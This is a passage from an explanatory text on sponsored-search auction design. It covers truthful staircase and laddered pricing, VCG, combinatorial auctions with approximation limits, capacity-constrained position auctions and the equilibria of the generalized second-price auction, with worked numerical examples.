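For advertiser 1 this is 10 × 200 − 1,400 = $600.

A search engine could add to the formula a fee or bonus for each advertiser that depended only on the rivals' bids, without changing which bid is best. But with a fee, an advertiser that won no clicks would lose money by taking part, and with a bonus, the search engine would pay firms just for bidding. If losers neither pay nor receive anything, only one payment rule is left.

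Textbooks often prove this uniqueness with calculus, treating the allocation as a smooth function of the bid. Apt and Heering (2022), in *Characterization of Incentive Compatible Single-Parameter Mechanisms Revisited*, point out that this method fails when the allocation is a staircase. Take one object and a single rival bid of 50 cents. The allocation curve has slope zero everywhere except at the jump, where its slope is undefined, so the calculus formula gives a price of zero instead of 50 cents. They found the uniqueness proof incomplete in Archer and Tardos and in two standard textbooks, but the result still holds, and they gave an elementary proof. Suppose two payment rules both make the same allocation rule truthful. By the sandwich, both must stay level along every step and rise by the same amount at every jump, so the difference between them never changes. A slot auction has finitely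 many steps, so it needs only this simple version of the proof.

A search engine may also want to assign slots partly at random, for instance to learn how often people click on a new ad. Feuerstein, Heiber and Mydlarz, in *Truthful stochastic and deterministic auctions for sponsored search*, show that the same result then holds with expected clicks in place of clicks. Suppose the search engine sorts the bids and then swaps the top two ads one time in four. Advertiser 1 expects 125 clicks if it bids between $2 and $4, and 175 if it bids more. With the higher bid, it pays 125 × $2 + 50 × $4 = $450 on average, which the search engine can collect as a fixed price of about $2.57 a click in either slot. This auction is truthful in expectation, meaning that bidding its true value is best for an advertiser that cares about its average payoff over the random draws. The randomness lowers welfare from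 $2,400 to $2,250 an hour.

### The price of a slot

For an auction that sorts by bid, the staircase gives a formula for every slot. Number the advertisers by their place in the order, so that *b*₁ is the highest bid, and let *x*ⱼ be the weight of slot *j*. The advertiser in slot *i* pays a total of

*b*ᵢ₊₁ × (*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ₊₁) + *b*ᵢ₊₂ × (*x*ᵢ₊₁ − *x*ᵢ₊₂) + … + *b*ₖ₊₁ × *x*ₖ.

Each term is a block of extra clicks times the bid that the advertiser had to beat to get them. In the running example, advertiser 1 pays $4 × 100 + $2 × 100 = $600, or $3 per click, and advertiser 2 pays $2 × 100 = $200, or $2 per click. The price per click is always an average of the lower bids, weighted by the size of the blocks.

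Under the next-price rule, advertiser 1 would pay $4 for each of its 200 clicks, including the 100 it could have had in the lower slot for $2 each, so bidding honestly may not be its best choice. If a click is worth $5 to it, an honest bid wins the first slot and earns 200 × ($5 − $4) = $200 an hour, while a bid of $3 wins the second slot and earns 100 × ($5 − $2) = $300. Under the truthful prices, the honest bid earns $400 and the $3 bid still earns $300.

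Ad quality changes only the thresholds. Suppose again that users click on advertiser 2's ad three times as often as on the others, which gives it the top score of 12, against 10 for advertiser 1 and 2 for advertiser 3. It must bid $0.67 to beat advertiser 3 and $3.33 to beat advertiser 1. Each of its blocks now contains 300 clicks, so it pays 300 × $0.67 + 300 × $3.33 = $1,200 an hour, or $2 a click. Under the next-price rule, it would pay $2,000 an hour.

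### Charging for harm

The same prices also follow from the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism (VCG), which William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed between 1961 and 1973. The search engine chooses the arrangement with the highest total value according to the bids, then charges each advertiser the loss its presence causes the others.

| Advertiser | Value of the others' clicks if it takes part | Value of the others' clicks if it stays away | Its payment |
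|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $400 | $1,000 | $600 |
| 2 | $2,000 | $2,200 | $200 |
| 3 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

If advertiser 1 did not bid, advertiser 2 would move up and gain 100 clicks worth $4 each, and advertiser 3 would get 100 clicks worth $2 each. These gains are the two blocks that make up the area on the graph.

Varian explains why these prices make truthful bidding optimal. An advertiser's profit equals the value of its own clicks, plus the value of the others' clicks according to their bids, minus the value the others would have had without it. Its bid can't affect the amount subtracted. If it bids its true value, the search engine maximizes the sum of the other two terms. A false bid makes the search engine maximize a different total, which can't increase the advertiser's profit.

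VCG would also work if each advertiser reported a separate value for every slot, but it requires the search engine to maximize total value, whereas the staircase gives prices for any monotone rule. Where both apply, they must give the same payments, because sorting by value is monotone and only one payment rule makes it truthful without charging the losers. These payments also arise in one equilibrium of the next-price auction.

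A search engine has to know the slot weights to quote a VCG price per click in advance, but Varian and Harris show that it can charge the right total without them. For each click on the ad in the first slot, it charges advertiser 1 the next bid, $4. For each click on the ad in the second slot, it credits advertiser 1 with the difference between the second and third bids, $4 − $2 = $2. After an hour with 200 clicks in the first slot and 100 in the second, advertiser 1 owes 200 × $4 − 100 × $2 = $600. Advertiser 1 receives the credit because, in its absence, the clicks in the second slot would have gone to advertiser 3, which values each click at $2 less than advertiser 2 does.

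### The laddered auction

The search engines of the early 2000s already had ranking rules and might have been reluctant to give them up. Aggarwal, Goel and Motwani (2006), in *Truthful Auctions for Pricing Search Keywords*, therefore took the ranking as given and looked for prices that would make it truthful. In their model, each advertiser's score is its bid times a public ranking weight that doesn't depend on the bid. If all the ranking weights are 1, the search engine ranks by bid alone, as Overture did. If each weight is the ad's click rate in the first slot, it ranks roughly as Google did. Each ad can have its own click rate in each slot, as long as the rate doesn't rise down the page, so click rates need not be separable.

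Take the advertiser in slot *i*. Let *w* be its ranking weight, *c*ⱼ its own click rate in slot *j*, and *s*ⱼ the score of whoever is in place *j*. Its price per click is

[(*c*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ₊₁) × *s*ᵢ₊₁ ÷ *w* + (*c*ᵢ₊₁ − *c*ᵢ₊₂) × *s*ᵢ₊₂ ÷ *w* + … + *c*ₖ × *s*ₖ₊₁ ÷ *w*] ÷ *c*ᵢ.

The smallest bid that keeps this advertiser in slot *j* is *s*ⱼ₊₁ ÷ *w*. The advertiser pays this amount for each extra click it gets by being in slot *j* rather than one slot lower. For its other clicks, it pays what it would have paid in the lower slot. That payment is calculated the same way, and so on down the page, which is why Aggarwal and colleagues call the auction "laddered".

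Their example has four merchants and three slots:

| Merchant | Clicks per 1,000 searches in slots 1, 2 and 3 | Ranking weight | Bid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400, 300, 180 | 60 | $25 | 1,500 |
| B | 350, 250, 200 | 40 | $30 | 1,200 |
| C | 300, 250, 200 | 50 | $16 | 800 |
| D | 200, 180, 150 | 40 | $15 | 600 |

A takes the first slot, B the second and C the third. To beat D, merchant A needs a bid of 600 ÷ 60 = $10. It needs $13.33 to beat C and $20 to beat B. The payments build up from the bottom slot:

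| Merchant | Clicks it would get in slot 3 | Extra clicks in slot 2 | Extra clicks in slot 1 | Total | Price per click |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 180 × $10 | 120 × $13.33 | 100 × $20 | $5,400 | $13.50 |
| B | 200 × $15 | 50 × $20 | none | $4,000 | $16 |
| C | 200 × $12 | none | none | $2,400 | $12 |

D pays nothing. B pays more per click than A, even though B's slot is worse, because A's larger ranking weight lets A beat any given score with a smaller bid.

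#### Why it is truthful, and why nothing else is

Aggarwal and colleagues prove by contradiction that honest bidding is optimal. They suppose that some other rank would be more profitable for a merchant than the rank its honest bid earns. Among the most profitable ranks, take the one closest to the honest rank. If it is lower on the page, moving up one place adds clicks at no more than its honest bid per click, so the merchant doesn't lose by moving. If it is higher, moving down one place gives up clicks that cost at least as much as they are worth, so the merchant doesn't lose then either. In both cases a rank closer to the honest one is equally profitable, which contradicts having chosen the closest. The honest rank is therefore as profitable as any other.

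In the example, suppose B's true value is its bid of $30. In the second slot, its profit is 200 × $15 + 50 × $10 = $3,500 per 1,000 searches. In the third slot, its profit would fall to $3,000. To take the first slot, B would have to beat A's score by bidding more than 1,500 ÷ 40 = $37.50. The 100 extra clicks would each cost $7.50 more than they are worth, reducing its profit to $2,750.

Suppose another truthful auction uses the same ranking. Its charge to B for a given slot can't depend on B's exact bid, or B would choose the cheapest bid that wins that slot. Let *E* be the extra charge for moving from the second slot to the first. If B's value were $37.51, its honest bid would win the first slot, so *E* could be at most 100 × $37.51, or B would bid a little less and take the second slot. If its value were $37.49, its honest bid would win the second slot, so *E* would have to be at least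 100 × $37.49, or B would bid a little more and take the first. The same reasoning applies to values arbitrarily close to $37.50, so *E* must be 100 × $37.50 = $3,750, which is the laddered charge. The same argument determines every other step on the ladder, starting from a charge of zero for losers.

### Rankings that VCG cannot reproduce

A search engine can adjust VCG by multiplying each advertiser's reported value by a fixed weight, so that some advertisers count for more, and by adding a fixed bonus to certain arrangements. It then chooses the arrangement with the largest adjusted total. With suitable payments, these rules remain truthful. *A modular approach to Roberts' theorem*, by Dobzinski and Nisan, restates a 1979 result that no other rules are truthful if bidders can have any preferences and the rule can produce at least three outcomes.

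Slot auctions allow truthful rules beyond weighted VCG. If click rates are separable, a weighted VCG rule can reproduce every ranking in the laddered auction's family, with each advertiser's VCG weight equal to its ranking weight divided by its click rate in the first slot. If click rates are not separable, weighted VCG can fail to reproduce the ranking even with two advertisers. In an example from Aggarwal and colleagues, A and B compete for two slots, and the search engine wants to rank them by bid alone. Both have a click rate of 0.4 in the first slot. In the second slot, A's click rate is still 0.4, but B's is only 0.2.

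Under weighted VCG, A's clicks add the same amount to the total in both orders. Putting B first adds 0.2 × B's bid × B's weight, and the bonuses add a constant, so whether B goes first depends only on B's bid. Ranking by bid puts A first whenever A's bid is higher, so no choice of weights and bonuses can reproduce that ranking. The ladder does give truthful prices for it. A pays nothing, because its bid never changes its clicks. B pays A's bid for each extra click when it comes first, and nothing when it comes second.

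Aggarwal and colleagues prove that whenever click rates aren't separable and there are more advertisers than slots, some ranking exists that no weighted VCG rule reproduces. When two advertisers have equal scores, a tiny change in either bid reverses their order, so a VCG rule that copies the ranking must treat both orders as equally good. This must hold whether they are competing for the top two slots, the next two or the last one, which is possible only if both ads lose the same proportion of their clicks at each step down the page. Adding fixed bonuses to the VCG rule doesn't help, because doubling every bid leaves the ranking unchanged but halves the size of a fixed bonus relative to the bids.

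A search engine could instead drop its ranking and use ordinary VCG. Aggarwal and colleagues object to this with an example. Advertiser A has a click rate of 0.8 in both slots, while B has 0.15 in the first and 0.1 in the second. VCG always puts A second, however much it bids, and they think A would find this unacceptable. The objection is weak within their own model. A gets as many clicks in the second slot as in the first, and it pays nothing for them because it causes B no harm. A could reasonably complain only if it valued the top position for some other reason, such as prestige.

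### What honest bidders and the search engine gain

If click rates are separable, and the search engine ranks ads by bid times quality and charges these prices, honest bidding maximizes welfare. This result depends on the ranking as well as the prices, so a truthful auction that ranks ads differently can produce lower welfare.

With truthful prices, a merchant needs to know only its own value per click to bid well. Aggarwal and colleagues observe that under the next-price rule a merchant's best bid depends on what the others bid, and that merchants often had to hire expensive consultants or intermediaries to find it. A truthful bid also remains right when the page layout changes. Varian and Harris give this as one reason why Google adopted a version of VCG in late 2012 for contextual ads, which appear on other websites and match the text of the page. These ads can run in a row, where every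 position gets about the same clicks, or in a column, where the positions differ a lot, and advertisers don't know the layout in advance. VCG also made it easier to price a single enlarged ad in place of four ordinary ones. Google's engineers found the system harder to build than its elegant design suggested, because of the many special cases.

No advertiser pays more per click than its bid. The price per click for each block on its ladder is the bid it would need to beat an advertiser ranked below it. Each of these prices is at most its own bid, so their average is too. An advertiser that bids its true value therefore never loses money on its clicks.

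The search engine can also compute the prices quickly by sorting the scores and working up from the bottom slot, adding one block at a time. Even when every ad has its own click rates, a page with eight slots needs only 36 blocks in all.

### What the search engine can still choose

Once the search engine has chosen its ranking, only one set of prices makes truthful bidding optimal. Suppose it charged advertiser 1 ten percent more, $2.20 and $4.40 a click for the two blocks. If advertiser 1's value were $4.20, an honest bid would beat advertiser 2's $4 and win extra clicks at $4.40 each, so advertiser 1 would do better to bid less than $4. A discount creates the opposite problem. If the second block cost $3.60 a click and advertiser 1's value were $3.80, it would gain by bidding above $4. Aggarwal and colleagues note that the laddered auction earns the most revenue of any truthful auction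 with its ranking, but this is true only because no other truthful auction has that ranking.

A search engine that keeps its auction truthful can change its revenue only by changing who gets which clicks. It can use other ranking weights or refuse bids below a minimum, as Myerson's revenue-maximizing auctions do. The new allocation must still be monotone, and some natural changes violate this requirement. Aggarwal and colleagues warn that their auction stops being truthful if the search engine looks at the bids and then shows the number of slots that would bring in the most money.

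Suppose a click in the running example is worth $5 to advertiser 2 instead of $4. With honest bids of $10, $5 and $2, the ladder brings in $900 an hour from two slots. A single slot brings in 200 × $5 = $1,000, so the search engine shows one ad and advertiser 2 gets nothing. If advertiser 2 bids $3.50 instead, two slots bring in $750 and one brings in $700, so the search engine shows both ads. Advertiser 2 then gets 100 clicks at $2 each and makes a profit of $300. Its clicks fall from 100 to none as its bid rises past $4, so no payment rule can make this auction truthful.

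## How slot auctions differ from general combinatorial auctions

Staircase prices make truthful bidding optimal because each advertiser has a single private number, whereas bidders in other auctions can have many. *Truth Revelation in Approximately Efficient Combinatorial Auctions*, by Lehmann, O'Callaghan and Shoham, studies combinatorial auctions, in which a seller offers several items at once and bidders can bid on bundles of them. Bundle bids are useful when a bundle's value differs from the sum of its parts. A left shoe and a right shoe are worth more together than the sum of their separate values, while two tickets to the same performance are worth less than that sum to someone who needs only one. If the seller auctioned the shoes separately, one bidder might end up with the left shoe and another with the right.

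How much a bidder has to report depends on how many bundles it can value separately. With ten items for sale, there are three main cases:

| Auction | Numbers each bidder reports | Finding the best allocation | Truthful prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot auction | 1 | Sort the bids | Staircase prices, for any monotone rule |
| Each bidder wants one item | 10 | Solve a matching problem | VCG |
| Bidders value every bundle | 1,023 | No fast method known for large auctions | VCG, if the seller finds the exact optimum |

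### When each bidder wants one item

In the assignment model of Shapley and Shubik, a bidder wants at most one item but can value the ten items in any way. Sorting no longer works, because bidders may disagree about which item is best. Take the AI-written answer about a trip to Rome, with two slots for ads, and suppose that three advertisers value the slots like this:

| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 |
|---|---|---|
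| Airline | $600 | $200 |
| Hotel | $300 | $500 |
| Restaurant | $400 | $350 |

The best arrangement gives slot 1 to the airline and slot 2 to the hotel, for a total of $1,100. Ten bidders and ten items can be matched in 3,628,800 ways, but linear programming, a standard method for optimizing under constraints, finds the best matching without trying them all.

The best arrangement always has prices that support it, meaning that at those prices each bidder likes its own item at least as much as any other. Here, $400 for slot 1 and $350 for slot 2 are such prices. The airline makes $200 in slot 1 and would lose $150 in slot 2. The hotel makes $150 in slot 2 and would lose $100 in slot 1. The restaurant can't make a profit in either. Lower prices wouldn't work, because the restaurant would then want a slot too.

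These are also the VCG payments, since without the airline the restaurant would get slot 1, and without the hotel it would get slot 2. Varian credits Demange and Gale (1985) with proving that VCG always charges the lowest supporting prices in this model. The $600 and $200 that advertisers 1 and 2 pay in the running example are also the lowest supporting prices.

When a bidder reports ten numbers, "raising one's bid" has no single meaning, so the simple monotonicity test is not enough to ensure truthfulness. A truthful auction must in effect offer each bidder a price for every item that doesn't depend on the bidder's own report, then give the bidder the item that is most profitable at those prices. VCG does this, and the seller can find the exact optimum quickly, so a truthful auction in the assignment model can be both fast and welfare-maximizing.

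### When bidders value every bundle

Ten items make 1,023 possible bundles, and every extra item roughly doubles the number. With 30 items, a bidder would have more than a billion values to report. VCG is still truthful, but the seller has to find the best allocation exactly. Ten items can be divided among ten bidders in about 26 billion ways, counting those that leave items unsold. A computer can still solve an auction of that size with a clever method, but the work grows fast as auctions get larger.

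Finding the best allocation is hard even when bidders' reports are short. Lehmann and colleagues consider single-minded bidders, each of whom wants one particular bundle and reports only that bundle and a price. They say this is not far from reality, citing an auction of timber rights in New Zealand in which most bidders wanted all the locations in one area. To prove that the problem is hard, they take any network of points and links, treat each link as an item, and let each point be a bidder who offers $1 for all the links that touch it. Two bidders conflict exactly when a link joins their points, so the best allocation is the largest set of points with no links between them. Finding that set is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that stays fast on large networks, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

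Even an approximate answer is hard to get. With *m* items, a fast algorithm that always achieved substantially more than 1/√*m* of the best welfare would imply that NP = ZPP, a result in complexity theory that few expect. A simple algorithm reaches 1/√*m*. It divides each bid by the square root of the number of items in its bundle, sorts the results from highest to lowest, and goes down the list granting every bid that doesn't conflict with one already granted. With 100 items, it always gets at least a tenth of the best welfare, and usually much more.

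### Why VCG payments fail on an approximate allocation

If a seller uses a fast algorithm like this and charges VCG payments on its result, a truthful bidder can lose money. Lehmann and colleagues give an example in which the algorithm sorts bids by average price per item. Red bids $10 for item A, Green bids $19 for A and B together, and Blue bids $8 for B. The averages are $10, $9.50 and $8, so the algorithm gives A to Red and B to Blue, for a total of $18, which is $1 below the maximum. The other bidders get $8 of value when Red takes part and would get $19 without Red, because Green would win both items. VCG therefore charges Red the difference, $11, for an item it values at $10, so Red would do better to bid $9 and lose.

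As in a slot auction, the remedy is to charge each winner the smallest bid that would still have won. Red has to beat Green's average, so it pays $9.50. Blue pays nothing, since Green would lose to Red even without Blue. This is truthful for single-minded bidders because the algorithm is monotone, meaning that offering more money or asking for fewer items never turns a winning bid into a losing one. However, the seller can lose revenue. With the exact optimum and VCG payments, Green would have won both items and paid $18.

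The remedy fails if even one bidder is interested in two bundles. Suppose Red bids $10 for A, and Green wants either B alone or A and B together. Sorting by average price gives Green both items if it bids more than $20 for the pair, and only B if it bids less. For Green to bid honestly, the extra charge for the pair must not depend on its bids.

- If the pair is worth just over $20 to Green and B alone just under $10, an honest bid wins the pair. Item A adds only about $10 to Green's value, so the extra charge can be at most about $10.
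- If the pair is worth just under $20 and B alone nothing, an honest bid wins only B. The pair would add almost $20, so the extra charge must be at least about $20, or Green would exaggerate.

No charge meets both conditions, so no payment rule makes this algorithm truthful for such bidders.

VCG payments make each bidder's profit rise and fall with total welfare, so if an algorithm misses the best allocation, a bidder may gain by lying to steer it to a better one. In *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*, Nisan and Ronen (2011) prove that, apart from negligible exceptions, an algorithm can prevent this only by choosing the exact best from some fixed set of allocations. For example, a seller could consider only allocations that give everything to one bidder. Picking the highest bid for the whole lot is fast and truthful, but with ten items and at least ten bidders it may achieve only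 a tenth of the best welfare.

Any such shortcut can also deny a bidder an item that nobody else wants. This happens when the fixed set leaves out some useful division of the items and each bidder wants exactly its share of that division. Nisan and Ronen call such mechanisms unreasonable.

The "second chance" mechanism is a compromise. A bidder that suspects a lie would improve the result can report its true values and separately have the algorithm test the lie. The bidder then has no reason to lie in any situation it knows about, which is a weaker guarantee than truthfulness.

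### How much welfare truthfulness costs

Researchers measure a fast mechanism by its approximation factor. A factor of 10 means that it always achieves at least a tenth of the best welfare. The factor depends on how bidders value bundles:

- Values are subadditive if a bundle is never worth more than the sum of any parts into which one divides it.
- They are submodular if an item adds less value the more items a bidder already has.
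- XOS values lie between these two classes. The bidder has several price lists and values a bundle at the highest total that any list gives it.
- Gross substitutes are a narrower class than submodular values and include bidders who want only one item.

In *Settling the Communication Complexity of VCG-based Mechanisms for all Approximation Guarantees*, Qiu and Weinberg (2024) compare the best fast algorithms with the best deterministic truthful mechanisms. An algorithm is "fast" here if the information bidders exchange grows at most polynomially with the number of items. The numbers in brackets are for 1,024 items and ignore constant factors.

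| Bidders' values | Fast algorithm, if bidders are honest | Best fast truthful mechanism without randomness |
|---|---|---|
| Any | √*m* (32) | *m* / log *m* (102) |
| Subadditive | 2 | √(*m* / log *m*) (10) |
| XOS or submodular | 1.58 or better | √(*m* / log *m*) (10) |
| Gross substitutes | 1 (exact) | 1 (exact, with VCG) |

The truthful mechanisms in the first three rows use Nisan and Ronen's fixed sets. An older version for arbitrary values divided the items into lots and sold only whole lots, so there were few enough bundles to compare. Qiu and Weinberg include many ways of dividing the items, so that for any small group of especially valuable items, at least one division puts each in a separate lot and the mechanism can allocate them separately. They also prove that no mechanism of this type can do better for arbitrary values, and that little improvement is possible for submodular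 values.

#### How far the gap has closed

Qiu and Weinberg show that no other kind of truthful mechanism can do better when computing time is limited and bidders can describe their values compactly, under a standard assumption about computational hardness. In that setting, requiring truthfulness without randomness reduces the welfare a mechanism can guarantee for submodular values by a factor that grows with the number of items.

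If the limit is on communication, what truthfulness costs depends on how strictly one defines it. Much of this literature calls an auction truthful if honesty is best as long as the others follow the strategies prescribed for some possible values. Dominant-strategy truthfulness, the standard for slot auctions, requires honesty to be best whatever the others do. The two definitions can differ when bidders exchange messages over several rounds. Suppose Alice speaks first, and Bob responds helpfully to one message and harmfully to another. If her honest message would draw the harmful response, she does better to send the other. A mechanism can protect her by guaranteeing a good result however Bob responds, or by making Bob commit before he hears from her. Either protection limits how far later messages can build on earlier ones.

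Qiu (2026), in *The Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design, Revisited*, uses this weakness to settle the strict case for arbitrary values. No fast deterministic dominant-strategy mechanism can achieve an approximation factor better than about *m* / log *m*, which Qiu and Weinberg's mechanism already achieves. For gross substitutes, the factor must be at least about (*m* / log *m*)^(1/7), even though VCG is fast and exact under the looser definition. For XOS values, the exponent is 1/5. Both bounds grow slowly, reaching about 1.9 and 2.5 for 1,024 items, ignoring constants, but the true factors may be much larger.

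Under the looser definition, the size of the gap for arbitrary values is still unknown. The best known deterministic truthful mechanism has a factor of *m* / log *m*, and nobody has ruled out one that matches the √*m* achievable when bidders are assumed honest. Researchers have found only constant-factor losses, and only in special cases. *Communication Separations for Truthful Auctions* (Ron, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) studies three bidders whose values are either subadditive or single-minded. It shows that a deterministic truthful mechanism needs communication exponential in the number of items to guarantee 36.6 percent of the best welfare, while a fast protocol that ignores incentives guarantees 50 percent.

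Randomness helps a great deal. *Improved Combinatorial Auctions with and without Samples* (Rubinstein and Singla, 2026) gives a mechanism for XOS bidders with an approximation factor proportional to log log *m* for *m* items, which is about 3 for 1,024 items before constants. Earlier factors were proportional to (log *m*)² in 2006, log *m* in 2012 and (log log *m*)² in 2021. Bidders arrive in random order, and the mechanism offers them either a price for each item or a single price for the whole lot. Each bidder takes its favorite option from what is left. Honesty is optimal because a bidder's own report can't change the prices it faces.

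Algorithms that are given the bidders' true values achieve a constant factor for XOS values, so the remaining gap is between a constant and log log *m*. It may never close entirely. Qiu shows that even with randomness and only two bidders, a fast dominant-strategy mechanism can't guarantee 99.99 percent of the best welfare for some gross-substitutes values, although a fast algorithm finds the exact optimum for them. Qiu's mechanism for two submodular bidders guarantees 61.8 percent, compared with 50 percent from handing out the items at random.

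### Why sorting avoids the trade-off

A slot auction also sells several items at once, but it avoids these difficulties. This is only partly because each advertiser has one private number. A single private number makes truthful prices easy to find, even for a monotone rule that misses the optimum, but it doesn't make the best allocation easy to find. Single-minded bidders would also have only one private number each if everybody knew which bundles they wanted, and the best allocation would still be hard to find.

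The best allocation is easy to find because each ad takes only one slot, so there are no bundles to compare, and every advertiser's values are proportional to the same slot weights. Sorting the bids therefore gives the exact optimum, and this method is fast and monotone. Advertisers also bid simultaneously, so none can respond to a rival's bid, and the two definitions of truthfulness coincide.

### Ads of different sizes

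Sorting stops being optimal if ads differ in size and must share limited space. A plain text ad may take one line, while an ad with a picture or video takes several. *Position Auctions with a Capacity Constraint* (Batziou, Birmpas and colleagues, 2026) studies this version of the slot auction. Each ad has a publicly known size, and the total size of the ads on the page can't exceed a limit. Size can also represent the bandwidth or computing power needed to show an ad. Value per click is still the only private number, but the search engine must now choose which ads to show as well as their order.

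When the slots have almost equal weights, the order hardly matters and the task becomes the knapsack problem: choose the most valuable set of objects that fits in a bag. This problem is NP-hard. Two obvious shortcuts are to favor the ads with the highest value or those with the highest value per unit of space. Both can fail badly. Suppose a page has eight slots of nearly equal weight and room for eight lines, and three kinds of ads compete:

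| Ads | Lines each | Value per click |
|---|---|---|
| One large ad | 8 | $1.01 |
| Eight ordinary ads | 1 | $1.00 |
| Eight tiny ads | 0.01 | $0.02 |

Choosing by value fills the page with the large ad, and choosing by value per line fills all eight slots with tiny ads worth 16 cents in total. Showing the eight ordinary ads would yield $8, almost eight times as much as the better of the two shortcuts.

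#### Making the allocation monotone

Batziou and colleagues begin with an algorithm that goes through the possible pairs of ad and slot in order of value per unit of space and assigns ads provisionally. A more valuable ad can displace another from its slot, and the displaced ad remains eligible for other slots. The algorithm stops at the first ad that doesn't fit. It isn't monotone. In a counterexample, five advertisers compete for a page with six units of space and four slots that get 100, 99, 98 and 50 clicks.

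| Advertiser | Value per click | Size of ad |
|---|---|---|
| A | $5.00 | 1 |
| B | $4.02 | 1 |
| C | $3.00 | 1 |
| D | $4.00 | 2 |
| E | $5.50 | 4 |

With honest bids, A, B and C take the first three slots. D pushes C down to the fourth, and E then doesn't fit. C gets 50 clicks. If C raises its bid to $4.01, D can't displace it and stays off the page. That leaves just enough space for E to push A out of the first slot. A then takes B's slot, B takes C's, and no space is left for C. C has lost all its clicks by bidding more, so no payment rule can make this algorithm truthful.

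To fix this, the new rule works out the whole chain of moves before making any of them. Putting E on top and moving A, B and C down one slot each would take seven units of space, one more than the page has, so the rule leaves everything as it was, with C in the third slot. To prove that the rule is monotone in general, Batziou and colleagues raise one advertiser's bid gradually and check each point where it overtakes a rival, either in value or in value per unit of space. None of these changes can move the advertiser down the page. Staircase prices then make the rule truthful.

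#### The guarantee

The new rule can still do badly when a small ad blocks a large one. Suppose an ad worth 10 cents a click takes up 1 percent of the page, and one worth $1 needs the whole page. The small ad has the higher value per unit of space, so the rule places it first. The large ad then doesn't fit, and welfare is only a tenth of the best possible. A smaller ad with a lower value would make the result even worse.

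Batziou and colleagues therefore add a random draw. Three times out of four the search engine uses the new rule, and otherwise it shows only the ad with the highest value, in the top slot. Let *R* be the welfare from the new rule and *H* the welfare from showing the highest-value ad alone. They prove that the best possible welfare is at most 3*R* + *H*, by dividing the ads in the best arrangement into two groups:

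- For some ads, the rule considered the ad for its slot in the best arrangement before it stopped. The value of each of these is no more than that of an ad the rule chose, either the one in the same slot or the ad itself in a slot at least as good. No chosen ad has to cover more than two of them, so together they are worth at most 2*R*.
- The remaining ads have no more value per unit of space than the ad at which the rule stopped, and they fit on the page. The arrangement that the rule rejected would have taken up more than the whole page, at a value per unit at least as high, so it was worth more than these ads. It was worth at most *R* + *H*, because adding one ad can't raise welfare by more than *H*.

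The random mixture yields ¾*R* + ¼*H* on average, which is a quarter of 3*R* + *H*, so its approximation factor is 4 regardless of the number of slots or advertisers. The analysis can't be improved, because in the example with the small ad, the mixture's share of the best welfare approaches one quarter as the ad shrinks. The mechanism is universally truthful, meaning that honesty would be best even for an advertiser that knew the result of the draw. This is a stronger property than truthfulness in expectation.

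The random draw protects against the worst case but lowers average welfare. Batziou and colleagues simulated 4,000 auctions with 12 advertisers and eight slots for each combination of page capacity and slot weights. The new rule alone gave higher welfare than the mixture in every combination, and it was always optimal when any eight ads would fit on the page. The new rule is also truthful without the draw, so a search engine whose ads are never very large could reasonably use it alone and give up the worst-case guarantee.

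It isn't known whether a deterministic truthful rule can guarantee a constant fraction of the optimal welfare, or whether a fast truthful rule can get arbitrarily close to the optimum. The proof also assumes that every ad has the same click rate in a given slot, so all advertisers rank the slots alike.

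## The generalized second-price auction and its equilibria

Google and Yahoo built their search businesses on the next-price rule, which is not truthful. Economists call it the generalized second-price auction, or GSP, because with a single slot it is the ordinary second-price auction. With several slots, an advertiser's best bid depends on its rivals' bids, so predicting the outcome requires finding the auction's possible equilibria.

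The search engine ranks ads by bid, or by bid times ad quality, and each advertiser pays per click the lowest bid that would have kept its place. When the ranking uses bids alone, this price is the next-highest bid. In Varian's version, if there are fewer bidders than slots, the last advertiser pays a reserve price, a minimum that the search engine sets. In early 2006 Google's reserve price was 5 cents.

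### When honesty fails

In the running example, the slots get 200 and 100 clicks an hour, and a click is worth $10, $4 and $2 to advertisers 1, 2 and 3. If they bid these values, GSP charges advertiser 1 $800 an hour and advertiser 2 $200, while VCG would charge them $600 and $200. Edelman and colleagues show that, for the same bids, no advertiser pays less under GSP than under VCG, because GSP charges the next-highest bid for every click.

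Advertiser 1 still has no reason to bid less than $10, because moving down to the second slot would cut its profit from $1,200 to $800. The answer changes when the slots are nearly alike. Edelman and colleagues suppose that the second slot gets 199 clicks instead of 100:

| Advertiser 1's bid | Its slot | Profit under GSP | Profit under VCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 (honest) | First | 200 × ($10 − $4) = $1,200 | $2,000 − $402 = $1,598 |
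| $3 | Second | 199 × ($10 − $2) = $1,592 | 199 × ($10 − $2) = $1,592 |

Under GSP, taking the first slot instead of the second gives advertiser 1 one extra click but raises the price of the other 199 from $2 to $4, so it does better to bid $3. Under VCG, it pays $4 for the extra click and $2 for each of the other 199, so bidding truthfully earns it $6 more than bidding $3.

### Two kinds of equilibrium

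A set of bids is a Nash equilibrium if no advertiser can gain by changing only its own bid. Under GSP, an advertiser that moves up must outbid the holder of the higher slot, and then pays that holder's bid. An advertiser that moves down pays only what the holder of the lower slot pays now, which is the next bid below that holder's. A high bid can therefore protect a slot even if nobody pays it.

Suppose a click is worth $7 to advertiser 2 instead of $4, and the slots again get 200 and 100 clicks. Advertiser 2 bids $7, advertiser 1 bids $2.50 and advertiser 3 bids $2. Advertiser 2 gets the first slot at $2.50 a click, and advertiser 1 gets the second at $2.

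- Advertiser 1 makes 100 × ($10 − $2) = $800 an hour. To take the first slot it would have to pay $7 a click, and it would make only $600.
- Advertiser 2 makes 200 × ($7 − $2.50) = $900. In the second slot it would make $500.
- Advertiser 3 would have to pay $2.50 for clicks worth $2 to it.

No advertiser gains by changing its bid, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But the advertiser with the highest value doesn't get the top slot, so welfare is $2,400 an hour when it could be $2,700.

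Edelman and colleagues doubt that such bids would last, because an advertiser can raise its own bid to cut the profit of the advertiser above it. Advertiser 1 can raise its bid to $4.60 without paying more, since advertiser 3's bid sets its price. Advertiser 2's profit in the first slot then falls to $480, so it would do better dropping to the second slot, where it makes $500. Advertiser 1 then moves up to the first slot, pays at most $4.60 a click and makes at least $1,080.

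They therefore concentrate on locally envy-free equilibria, in which no advertiser would gain by taking the slot just above at the price paid there. The example is not locally envy-free, because advertiser 1 would make $1,500 in the first slot at $2.50 a click. Varian calls these equilibria symmetric Nash equilibria and defines them by requiring that every advertiser prefer its own slot to every other slot at current prices. Checking this for neighboring slots is enough.

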